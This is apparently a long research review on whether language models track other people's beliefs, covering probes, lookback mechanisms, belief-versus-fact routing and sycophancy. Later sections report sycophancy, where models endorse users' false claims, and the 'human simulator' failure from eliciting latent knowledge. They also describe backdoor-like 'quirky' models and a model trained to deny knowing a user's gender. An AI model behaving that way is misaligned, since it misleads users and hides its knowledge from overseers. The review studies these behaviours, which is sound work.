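The standard test of whether someone can attribute beliefs to others is the false-belief task. For example, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, and Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer. While he is outside, Carla replaces the beer with water. The correct answer to what Bob believes the bottle contains is beer. Answering "water" would be an egocentric error, because it relies on what the test-taker knows rather than what Bob knows. The 1985 test with autistic children had the same structure.

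One such question proves little, because a reader who always names the original drink will pass. Good test sets therefore include control versions in which Bob watches Carla change the drink, or hears about it, so the right answer is "water". Only a reader who tracks what Bob has seen and heard will get every version right.

In *Think Twice* (2023), Alex Wilf and colleagues reported that models also do better on such tests when prompted to take a character's perspective. The model first picks out the parts of the story that the character knows about, then answers from those parts alone. After the first step, Bob's story no longer mentions water, so a question about his belief becomes an ordinary question about what is in a bottle. This purely behavioural evidence suggests that models can work out what Bob knows when prompted to, but it does not show how they represent his belief.

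### Probes for the character and the reader

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) made an early attempt to find characters' beliefs inside a model. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, and stories from a test set called BigToM. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement follows, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers gave each statement two labels, one for whether the character would think it true and one for whether an all-knowing reader would.

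Each layer of a network runs many attention operations in parallel, called attention heads. Zhu and colleagues trained probes on each head's output at the last token. Probes on many heads could detect the reader's belief, and the best did so with 97–98% accuracy. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, and the best averaged 76–78% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data.

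The lower figure is still informative, because simple wording cues can't easily produce it. Let *y* be +1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false. Let *s* be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she didn't. The statement is true for Noor exactly when

*s* × *y* = +1.

No weighted sum of *s* and *y* reproduces this product. The best one gets three of the four combinations right, or 75%, with perfect accuracy on one version of the stories and chance accuracy on the other. But the best head was right 81% of the time when the character's belief was true and 76% when it was false. So before the probe read its activations, the network must have at least partly combined what happened with what the character saw.

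Zhu and colleagues describe the all-knowing reader's belief as the model's own. That seems too strong, since a network can represent what is true in a story without representing itself as believing it. The probes compare the facts of the story with a character's view of them, so they don't test whether the model uses the same machinery to represent its own beliefs and those of others.

The researchers then steered the attention heads on which their probes had been most accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about a character's belief.

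| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, away from "true for the reader" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B, towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

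Without steering, Mistral made egocentric errors in most of the stories where the character missed the change. Steering towards "true for the character" alone didn't help, but weakening the reader's belief did. Similarly, in the toy network for the meeting example, the calendar's day could outweigh the day the user had in mind. In DeepSeek-7B, steering raised accuracy for characters who had missed the change, but the share of stories with both versions right barely moved, so the model hardly got better at telling the two versions apart. The errors were also partly a weakness of small models, since GPT-4 answered 98% of the same false-belief questions correctly without steering.

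The direction also improved accuracy on questions other than those used to find it. In stories where the character missed the change, it raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the character's next action from 30% to 40%. When Mistral had to infer the character's belief from an action, accuracy rose from 22% to 38% on these stories but fell from 91% to 73% on the matching true-belief stories. On ToMi, a test set written in a quite different style, false-belief accuracy rose from 64% to 71%.

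Steering Mistral in the direction that helped most barely changed its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning (57.5% before and 57.7% after). So the direction matters for several kinds of question about characters, but not for everything the model does. Few MMLU questions require keeping track of where objects are, however, so this result doesn't rule out that the model also uses the direction for general computation.

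### How a lookback works

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism itself in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They built a dataset called CausalToM from 103 character names, 21 objects and 23 contents, so that they could change any part of a story without changing the rest. Its stories are like the first part of Bob and Carla's, in which Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee. The model then answers a question about what one of the characters believes a container holds.

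No one in these stories secretly changes a drink, so no character ever holds a false belief. The model instead has to recognize when a character doesn't know something. If neither character can see what the other does, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown", and "coffee" would be an egocentric error. The prompt also tells the model that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, which is the kind of principle theory-theory describes. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have used this principle without being told.

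Most of the analysis concerns Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. It answered 95% of the questions correctly when the stories didn't mention who could see whom, and 92% when they did. The much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% and 9% correctly.

The researchers used causal mediation analysis, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the first story is about David and Carla, but the question asks about Bob, so the model answers "unknown". The second story is identical except that Bob replaces David. Copying the activations at Bob's name from the second run into the first changes the answer to "beer", so those activations contain the information the model needed. Repeating this at different layers and tokens shows where the information is at each stage.

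From such results, Prakash and colleagues worked out a possible algorithm. In it, the network gives each character, object and content an order marker, which records only whether it is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are marked first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are marked second.

The network then uses copies of each marker to retrieve information. One copy, the *address*, stays beside a piece of information called the *payload*. Another copy, the *pointer*, moves to a later token where the network may need the payload. In a step called a *lookback*, attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward to that token.

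Attention is well suited to this. If *r*ₜ is the activation at a later token and *r*ₛ the activation at an earlier one, an attention head computes

*q*ₜ = *W*_Q *r*ₜ and *k*ₛ = *W*_K *r*ₛ,

where *W*_Q and *W*_K are learned matrices. The weight that the later token gives to the earlier one is proportional to exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ₛ / √*d*), with *d* the length of the two vectors. The pointer supplies *q* and the address supplies *k*, so a match produces a large product and draws attention to the right place. A third matrix determines what information the head copies from there.

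Two lookbacks answer a question about Carla and the cup:

- The *binding lookback* finds the right entry. The activation on "beer" holds the address "first character, first object" and the payload "first content". The activation on "coffee" holds "second character, second object" and "second content". The question produces the pointer "second character, second object", which matches the address on "coffee" and fetches "second content".
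- The *answer lookback* fetches the word. "Second content" now serves as a pointer, matches the same marker on "coffee" and brings that word to the last token, where the model gives its answer.

If "first" is written as (1, 0) and "second" as (0, 1), the address on "beer" is (1, 0, 1, 0), with the character's marker before the object's, and the address on "coffee" is (0, 1, 0, 1). The pointer for Carla and the cup is also (0, 1, 0, 1), so its dot product is 2 with the address on "coffee" and 0 with the address on "beer". If the learned matrices magnify these scores to 6 and 0, "coffee" receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 1), or about 99.8%, of the attention.

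A question about Bob and the cup is harder. The pointer is (1, 0, 0, 1), and its dot product with each address is 1. A head that added up the two matches would split its attention equally between beer and coffee, although the right answer is "unknown". The published algorithm avoids the tie by requiring character and object to match together, but its pseudocode has no step that turns a failed match into "unknown". It therefore explains how the model retrieves what a character knows better than how it determines that a character doesn't know something.

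### Testing the algorithm by swapping activations

The main evidence for the lookbacks comes from swaps that should produce a surprising answer. Prakash and colleagues tested each prediction on 80 pairs of stories. In the table, the original question is about Carla's cup, and the answer without any swap is "coffee".

| Where the activations are swapped | How the second story differs | Predicted answer | Layers where the prediction holds |
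|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, after the answer lookback | Characters and containers in reverse order, new drinks | "Tea", the second story's answer | After 56 |
| Last token, before the answer lookback | The same | "Beer" | 34–52 |
| The words for the two drinks | The two sentences in reverse order | "Beer" | 33–38 |
| Names and containers, with activations on the drinks held fixed | Characters and containers in reverse order, new drinks | "Beer" | 20–34 |

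The second row is the most persuasive. Carla and her cup come first in the second story, so the right answer there is the first drink, tea. If the activation at the last token held the word "tea", or some richer representation of Carla's belief, the swap should make the model answer "tea". If it held only the marker "first content", the model should answer with the first drink in the original story, beer. The model answered "beer", which is not the right answer to either question.

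The experiment in the third row separates the effect of the markers from that of the words. Both stories contain "beer" and "coffee", and the researchers replaced the activation on each word with the activation on the same word in the other story. The drinks stayed the same, but their markers switched, and the answer switched too. For the last row, the researchers also ran the swap without holding the activations on the drinks fixed. The pointer and the address changed together and still matched, so the answer rarely changed, as the algorithm predicts.

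A third lookback handles stories in which one character can see the other. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob knows about the coffee, and the answer to the question about Bob and the cup should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the network gives the new sentence its own marker. When the model processes the question, a *visibility lookback* uses that marker to fetch information about the person Bob can see.

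They tested this by swapping in activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla. Swapping only those on the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10–23, and swapping only those on the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they swapped both. This is what we would expect if one set of tokens held the address and the other held the pointer, so that changing only one broke the match.

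The researchers think the payload is probably Carla's order marker. In the toy calculation, replacing Bob's marker with Carla's would change the pointer from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0, 1), which points to the coffee. They call this speculative because stories with two characters aren't enough to determine exactly what the payload represents.

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the same pattern of results. With three characters and three containers, none of the three models could consistently answer questions about who had seen what. Qwen could still answer questions about stories in which nobody saw anyone else, and it used the same binding and answer lookbacks.

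The team also repeated some of the swaps on BigToM, whose stories do contain false beliefs. Llama-3-70B again seemed to use order markers and lookbacks, in similar layers, but the directions that carried the markers differed significantly from those in CausalToM. So a real model, like the toy network, can apply one kind of procedure to different representations, even within stories about characters.

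### Pointers in tasks without minds

The binding and answer lookbacks best fit the view that models track beliefs with machinery they also use for other computation, because little in the lookbacks is specific to minds. The network treats Bob and the bottle as items with positions in a list, and each provides half of an address. The procedure doesn't fit simulation theory, because no part of it runs Bob's reasoning on pretend inputs. It also doesn't need a principle about how beliefs work once the network has stored each drink under the right character.

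Earlier research on entity tracking (keeping track of things in a text and their properties) supports this. Prakash and colleagues took the order markers from work by Qin Dai and colleagues (2024) on how models link items in a text to each other. Other studies they cite found that a small set of attention heads uses an item's position to retrieve its properties. Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière (2025) trained a network on simple computer programs and found that it learned in stages to look up the value of a variable. Finding the value of *x* is much the same problem as finding the drink that Bob poured, although a program has no beliefs.

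This is still a resemblance between experiments on different tasks and often different models. Prakash and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the same components to answer questions about Bob and questions that don't involve people. A closely matched test would replace the characters with two stock lists. List A records that the bottle contains beer, and list B records that the cup contains coffee. If asked what the cup contains according to list A, the model should again answer "unknown". Researchers could take the pointer from the last token of this text and insert it into the story about Bob and Carla. If the model then named the drink in the matching position, the two tasks would share a format as well as a general method.

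The visibility lookback is the part most likely to involve something specific to minds, since it deals with what people learn by seeing. But a task without people can have the same structure. If list A automatically copies every entry in list B, the right answer changes from "unknown" to "coffee", as it does when Bob can observe Carla. If a network handled both cases with the same components, all it would need to know about perception for this task is that "can observe" links one person's entries to another's.

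The stories also leave out much of what people do when they attribute beliefs, because Bob never has to infer anything. The four-year-olds who denied that another person could work out which sweet was in the bag had no trouble with retrieval, so a lookback alone wouldn't have helped them. A model that predicts what Bob will conclude from several facts must do more than find an entry, and that extra step could still use a theory of people or a form of simulation.

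### What else breaks

Swapping activations shows which ones affect a model's output on a story about beliefs, but not what else the same components do. Ablating those components can reveal their other functions if researchers also test unrelated abilities.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters, or learned numbers, that matter most for false-belief tasks. They estimated how much a slight change to each parameter would increase the model's error on these tasks. They took the most sensitive parameters and excluded those that also matter for predicting ordinary text. They then set each remaining parameter, at most 0.005% of those in each matrix, to the average value of the other parameters in its matrix.

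Changing selected parameters lowered Llama-3-8B's average score on false-belief stories and their controls from 62% to 49%. Accuracy on the false-belief questions fell from 66% to 32% in stories about a container with misleading contents, and from 48% to 20% in stories about an object that someone had moved. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

The altered models also lost other abilities, which suggests that the parameters Wu and colleagues found are not a module just for theory of mind. The models became much worse at repeating passages word for word, especially long ones, and most scored lower on MMLU. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text by rotating the vectors *q* and *k* by an angle that depends on that position. In Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use this method, they found no set of parameters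 that significantly reduced theory-of-mind scores when altered.

Damage to a model's handling of position would plausibly disrupt lookbacks, which depend on the order of items, though nobody has tested this directly. The models also had trouble copying text, so the altered parameters seem to play a basic role in reading a context. Most models still predicted ordinary text nearly as well as before, so they had not broken down completely, but the result is still weak evidence about beliefs in particular.

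The individual scores support this cautious reading. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on false beliefs about a container's contents rose from 87.5% to 96%, but it fell from 41% to 17% when the container was open and the character could see inside. The altered model may just have become more likely to answer with the label. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average stayed at about 38%. For each model, Wu and colleagues also tried altering many different numbers of parameters and reported the number that caused the largest drop, which probably exaggerates the effect.

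In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied a method from neuroscience to language models. Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing activity during stories about false beliefs with activity during closely matched control stories, such as ones about a picture that contains false information. The team used four sets of stories to make the same kind of comparison and selected the units (single numbers in a layer's output) whose values differed most between the two types of story.

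The main question was whether theory of mind shares machinery with pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at many, so this correlation alone is weak evidence of shared machinery. But accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks predicted pragmatic accuracy better than two general language tests did.

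In an exploratory analysis, disabling the theory-of-mind units affected entity tracking much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics, while its effects on other datasets were less consistent. This result matters most for the two accounts. The researchers had chosen these units because they responded to mental states, so the effect on entity tracking is good evidence that theory of mind shares units with general computation. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the effects, because a small loss on all three kinds of task could also occur if the units help the model follow any complicated text.

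By contrast, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models have distinct groups of neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Disabling the neurons for one domain harmed tasks in that domain far more than tasks in the others. The separation was sharpest for language, where disabling the language neurons cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. A model with its physical-reasoning neurons disabled still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

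If social reasoning really depends on its own neurons, that favours a theory of people in general, but not machinery reserved for users, because the neuron groups serve social reasoning as a whole. The finding may also be compatible with the lookbacks. A model could store knowledge about people, such as how they react to an insult, in specialised neurons and use general-purpose attention to track who knows what. False-belief tasks would then need both. Separate scores for tasks that need only social knowledge and tasks that need only tracking would show whether models divide the two in this way.

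### From Bob to the user

The narrator of a story knows everything in it and usually states what each character has seen. In a conversation, the network has to infer who has access to what from the conversation's structure. Users normally know what they have written themselves, but they may lack information from elsewhere, such as the operator's system prompt or a calendar that the assistant has looked up. In the meeting example, no sentence states that the user cannot see the calendar entry.

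A model could still use the same lookbacks to track what a user believes. "The user" could replace Bob in the address, with "Tuesday" as the payload, and turn markers could replace the sentence that says what a character can see. Anthropic's finding that Claude uses the same emotion vectors for users and fictional people makes this plausible, but it concerns a different model, and emotions rather than beliefs. Fine-tuning could also have added a separate way of tracking users' beliefs, since assistants respond to users far more often than to fictional characters.

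A direct test would rewrite each story as a conversation. The system prompt would record that Carla filled the cup with coffee and that the user cannot see this record. The user would write, "I filled the bottle with beer." Researchers would then ask the model what the user believes the bottle contains and what the user believes the cup contains, the same two questions it answered about Bob. They could also take the pointer from the last token in Bob's story and insert it into the conversation. If the model answered with the drink in the corresponding position, it would be using the same format for characters and users.

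A failure to transfer pointers from stories to conversations would be harder to interpret, because the directions already differ between CausalToM and BigToM. The researchers should therefore also swap pointers between two sets of stories. If pointers transferred easily between the two sets but never from stories to conversations, the user would be the likely reason. If they didn't transfer between the two sets either, the result wouldn't be evidence about users in particular.

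Whatever the swaps show, researchers should then try ablation. Prakash and colleagues identified attention heads aligned with the answer lookback in stories. Disabling those heads and then asking the model about characters, users and stock lists would show which of the three depend on them. Researchers should also test whether the model can still copy a passage of text, because the damage in the experiment by Wu and colleagues extended to copying. Replacing ignorance with a false belief in the same conversations could also help locate the source of models' errors about users' false beliefs.

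## The user's beliefs and the model's own knowledge

The stories about Bob and Carla contain everything a model needs to answer, so it never has to weigh a character's belief against its own knowledge of the world. In conversations, the two often conflict, as when a user believes a common myth or expects a meeting on Tuesday when the calendar has it on Wednesday. Models then sometimes give the fact when asked what the user believes, or repeat the user's belief when asked for the fact.

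### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a test set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user writes "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?", where *p* is a true or false statement, and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", because the user has just said so. In a related task, the question is about someone else's belief, such as Mary's.

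The team later tested 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, for a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A press release from the publisher, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports how much worse the models did on false beliefs than on true ones:

| Models | "I believe that…" | "Mary believes that…" |
|---|---|---|
| Released before GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.6% | 15.5% |
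| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models rarely made this mistake about Mary but still made it about the user. James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and never says that the user believes it. Zou concludes that models don't yet have "a complete or consistent mental model of the human user".

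If the same machinery represented the beliefs of users and third parties, replacing "I" with "Mary" should make little difference, so the gap looks like evidence against shared machinery. The gap is also hard to explain as an egocentric error, because a model that projected its own knowledge onto others would presumably project it onto Mary too.

But the gap could also arise after the model has represented the belief. Developers train assistants to correct users' misconceptions, whereas Mary isn't in the conversation to be corrected. A model could represent both beliefs in the same way but correct only the user's. That would fit the researchers' observation that the models tended to correct users instead of acknowledging what they believed.

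### Checking the claim instead of the belief

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this explanation on ten open-weight models, including the recent Qwen 3.5. They replaced "I believe" with 17 other expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "I seriously doubt", the pattern reversed, and accuracy was 69% for false claims but only 54% for true ones. Someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken, so in both cases the models did worse when the user was wrong. We would expect this if the models were judging whether the user was right.

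The effect of users' confidence also fits this explanation. When users said they were 80% confident or less, the five largest models were at least 73% accurate. When users said they were 100% confident, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, even though the users had stated their belief as clearly as possible. An assistant has more reason to correct a false claim when the user is confident in it.

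Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a sample of this reasoning, 43% checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, the answers that followed such checks were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Since the prompt might have caused both the checking and the errors, Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction about fact-checking. For the expressions "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false claims changed as follows:

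| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| Must check the facts | 37% |
| None | 48% |
| May check the facts | 57% |
| Must not check the facts | 81% |

The instruction gives no information about the user, so the models must already have had most of what they needed. But the right answer is always "yes", so anything that makes a model say "yes" more often will look like an improvement. Adding questions about things the user doesn't believe would rule out that explanation.

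Nguyen and Salim controlled for this problem in another experiment, in which they reduced the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the model judged whether the same claims were true, where the right answer was "no", its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so the improvement wasn't just a bias towards "yes". The effect was small or inconsistent in the other nine models.

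These experiments cover only first-person beliefs, so they suggest why models fail on "I believe" but don't show why they succeed on "Mary believes". Researchers could test both cases with the same instructions. If models performed equally well in both cases when forbidden to fact-check, the original gap would no longer be a reason to think that they represent users separately.

### Crediting others with the model's knowledge

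An egocentric error would be to assume that the user already knows a claim is a myth, and perhaps to leave out an explanation the user needs. A model that answers "No, that's a myth" when asked what the user believes may not be making this error.

Recent tests still find errors of this kind about third parties. *OmniToM* (2026) asks models to state what each character in a story believes and to answer questions about the story. In some cases, the models answered every question correctly but credited a character with knowledge of an event that happened while the character was away. Tests that score only the final answers would miss these errors. FANToM, a test set from 2023, uses conversations in which someone leaves and the others then reveal new information. A rerun on newer models, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, found that they did much better than earlier ones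 but still worse than humans.

Some of these failures could simply be errors in tracking who was present. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) comes closer to testing projection. In its coordination game, a model and another player try to choose the same word. When the model had no information about the other player, its most common failure was to rely on its own perspective without good reason. It often invented or ignored information about what the other player knew, then chose a word related to itself. Simulation theory predicts a similar error, though a rule such as "other players know what I know" would produce this behavior too.

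Researchers could easily adapt a well-known experiment on people to language models and their users. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a 2000 study by Keysar and colleagues, which found that listeners interpreting a speaker's instructions considered objects the speaker couldn't see. In the adapted version, the user could upload two reports while the system prompt contains a newer one that the user can't see. If the user asks for a summary of "the latest report" and the model summarises the hidden one, it has made an egocentric error. Researchers could then have the request come from a colleague whose email the user has pasted in, and compare the error rates for the user and the colleague.

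### When the user's belief wins

Sycophancy is excessive accommodation of a user's views or preferences. In its factual form, the model endorses a claim because the user seems to believe it, even though it would otherwise reject that claim. The toy network for the meeting example can make this mistake. If a question about the actual day supplies *q* = (0.4, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), the user's belief (Tuesday) outweighs the calendar entry (Wednesday), and the network answers "Tuesday" even though it has stored both days correctly.

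Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for a similar view. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. They attributed the claim to the user, a neutral third party, or a credible source such as an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. The models gave way to claims attributed to each of these, but they followed credible sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than the neutral third party.

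*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had earlier found the same extra influence for users. First-person opinions caused more sycophancy than third-person ones in all seven models, by 13.6% on average. Shapira and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single process gives different sources different weights, because adoption also rose with the source's stated past accuracy. The first-person effect alone could also mean that models process users' beliefs separately.

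A user's false belief may change the models' answers through flattery rather than because the models treat it as evidence. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The false belief had a similar effect in both conditions, which is some evidence against flattery. But they also told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have suppressed flattery throughout.

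Their ablation experiment is more informative. They collected 512 examples in which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave way to the user. For each model, they estimated how much each weight (a learned parameter) contributed to this behaviour, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set the top 1,000 of the rest to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen. The models then gave way less often, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their general abilities changed little.

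The altered models were also less influenced by experts, reference works and tool results, even when these sources were correcting a mistake. The researchers had chosen the weights without using any of these sources. When they repeated the selection using only reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70–85%, so some of the weights may be specific to users.

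A lookup tool has no beliefs, so these results favour shared machinery over a separate theory of people. But the weights may affect only how much a claim counts, not how the model represents the person who made it. A simple follow-up would be to ask the altered models what the user thinks the answer is. If they still answered correctly, the ablation would have left their representation of the user intact and changed only its influence on the answer.

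### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

When a model agrees with a user, its answer doesn't show whether it still represents the right answer internally. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose developers use questions that people have answered to train a system to report what it knows. The system could learn to do so, or it could become a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe and reports that instead.

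A system that reports the truth and one that simulates human answers will agree wherever people are right. If people are wrong about 20 of 1,000 training questions, the truthful system will disagree with those 20 training answers and a perfect simulator with none, so training would slightly favour the simulator. The difference matters most when the evidence misleads people but not the system, because a simulator would then confirm their mistake.

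A good model of people makes this failure possible, since the system has to work out what they would believe. If the network also represented the truth in a distinguishable way, researchers might be able to read it directly. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues developed, tries to do so without human answers. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to assign them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. The probabilities should add up to 1 and be far from 0.5, so training minimises

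*L* = (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than knowledge can satisfy these conditions just as well. Suppose a film review is negative, but the prompt adds that Alice thinks it is positive. For the statement "The review is positive", a probe for the truth gives *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1, so *L* = 0. A probe for Alice's opinion gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0, so *L* is also 0. *L* therefore doesn't distinguish the truth from Alice's opinion, and in one of the team's experiments the method found a character's opinion instead of the truth. The team expected future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

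Probes can do better when researchers train them on known answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make errors when a particular character's name appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could still recover the right answers from the activations when the models wrote wrong ones. But these errors came from special training, and a model that learned to defer to people through ordinary training might not represent the right answer as distinctly from the answer it writes.

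In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write replies that suited a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. In every setting they tried, the best way to uncover hidden knowledge was to write the beginning of an answer and let the model continue. So a model's representation of its user can affect its replies even when it denies having the information, and researchers can sometimes find that information without access to the activations. *MechELK* (2026), which examines the model's internals, claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output is wrong or evasive. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the method attributes knowledge to a model that lacks it.

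### Probing for sycophancy

Researchers need to know a model's own answer before they can test whether it still represents that answer when it is being sycophantic. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) establishes this by asking the model a science or maths question before any user has given an opinion. It then builds conversations in which the user prefers either the model's original answer or a different one, and the assistant agrees with the user both times. A probe that detects only agreement can't tell these conversations apart, so they are a good test of whether the activations carry more than the user's opinion.

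Probes have predicted sycophancy with mixed success. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined models that reason in writing before they answer. In a version of Llama-8B, probes beat predictions from the text by 15.2 percentage points, so the activations seemed to carry information that was missing from the text. In Falcon-H1R, predictions from the text beat the probes by 8.7 points.

Steering results also vary. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that steering worked best on a subset of attention heads. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction in either model that could steer whether it gave in to pushback. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared different forms of sycophancy and traced one to fairly specific attention heads. Other forms had separable representations but much more diffuse mechanisms, so finding a direction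 for sycophancy doesn't mean there is a dedicated circuit for it.

*When Truth Is Overridden* compared how first-person and third-person opinions change a model's activations. For opinions from self-described experts, the cosine between the two changes was −0.04. We would expect a value near zero for most pairs of unrelated directions, and the prompts also differ in grammar, so this is weak evidence that models process users separately.

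### A shared slot for beliefs and facts

Swapping activations between runs can show how a network selects between a belief and a fact. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave several open models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models completed a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the real colour. The researchers searched for small sets of directions along which copying activations from one run to another changed the answer.

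One set of directions controlled which colour the model named. Directions found using only questions about belief also changed the answers about reality, 87–95% as effectively. Steele and colleagues call this shared set a value slot. A linear probe could still distinguish perfectly between colour words from the sentence about Anna's belief and those from the sentence about reality. The network therefore records the difference, but largely the same directions control both kinds of answer, so the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the network keeps beliefs and facts in separate places.

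The network selects one of the two colours at the end of the question, using what Steele and colleagues call a router. They found it by copying in activations from a text describing someone's belief about a different object in a third colour, such as green. In every case, the model's answer changed from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it to be. If the activations had carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". Copying from a text about reality changed the answer in the opposite direction. The belief router and the reality router were nearly perpendicular, and using one in place of the other had at most 28% of the normal effect.

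Removing the belief router in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0% and moved the answers towards the real colour. Removing the other router or random directions had almost no effect. So a model can make what looks like an egocentric error just by selecting the wrong one of two stored values, as the toy network does. It does not need to use its own mind as a stand-in for Anna's.

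The method is limited because the texts come from a small number of templates and the models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The texts also state what is real, so the model never needs to use its own knowledge.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, did test conflicts with facts that a model had learned in training. Mechanist is an automated research system that designed and ran the experiments itself. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, while the model has learned that it is in New Jersey. The system identified attention heads in Pythia-1B that seemed to matter for reporting either James's belief or the fact, then disabled them:

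| Heads disabled | Accuracy on the stated belief | Accuracy on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% |
| One head for beliefs | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads for facts | 100% | 21% |

Neither change did much harm to the model's prediction of ordinary text. The losses are selective in both directions, as we would expect if separate components handled beliefs and facts. But "Los Angeles" appears in the prompt and "New Jersey" doesn't, so the head for beliefs may simply copy the answer from the prompt. Copying would also explain the perfect score after the heads for facts were removed. Steele and colleagues avoided this problem by putting both colours in the prompt.

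Pythia-1B learned to report stated beliefs early in its training and only later to recall facts despite a conflicting belief. Under a strict simulation account, we would expect the reverse, because the model would need to handle its own beliefs before using them to model others. A simpler explanation is again that the model learned early to copy from its context. Still, Pythia-1B was never trained as an assistant, so at least some separation between beliefs and facts can develop before a model is trained to respond to users.

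### What partial separation means for the two accounts

A network could distinguish a person's belief from the truth without a separate theory of people, by storing both in the same format and retrieving one depending on the question. The value slot and the overlap between sycophancy and ordinary updating both support this shared-mechanism account. They don't particularly support simulation, because these experiments don't show the model running its own reasoning on someone else's beliefs.

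The belief router is better evidence for a theory of people in general, but it may not be specific to minds either. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report a shared router for other contexts that depart from present reality, including counterfactual, fictional and temporal ones. A sentence about what colour the cup was last year, for example, involves no beliefs. If the same router handles both beliefs and these other contexts, what looks like knowledge of minds may be a general way of keeping different versions of the facts separate.

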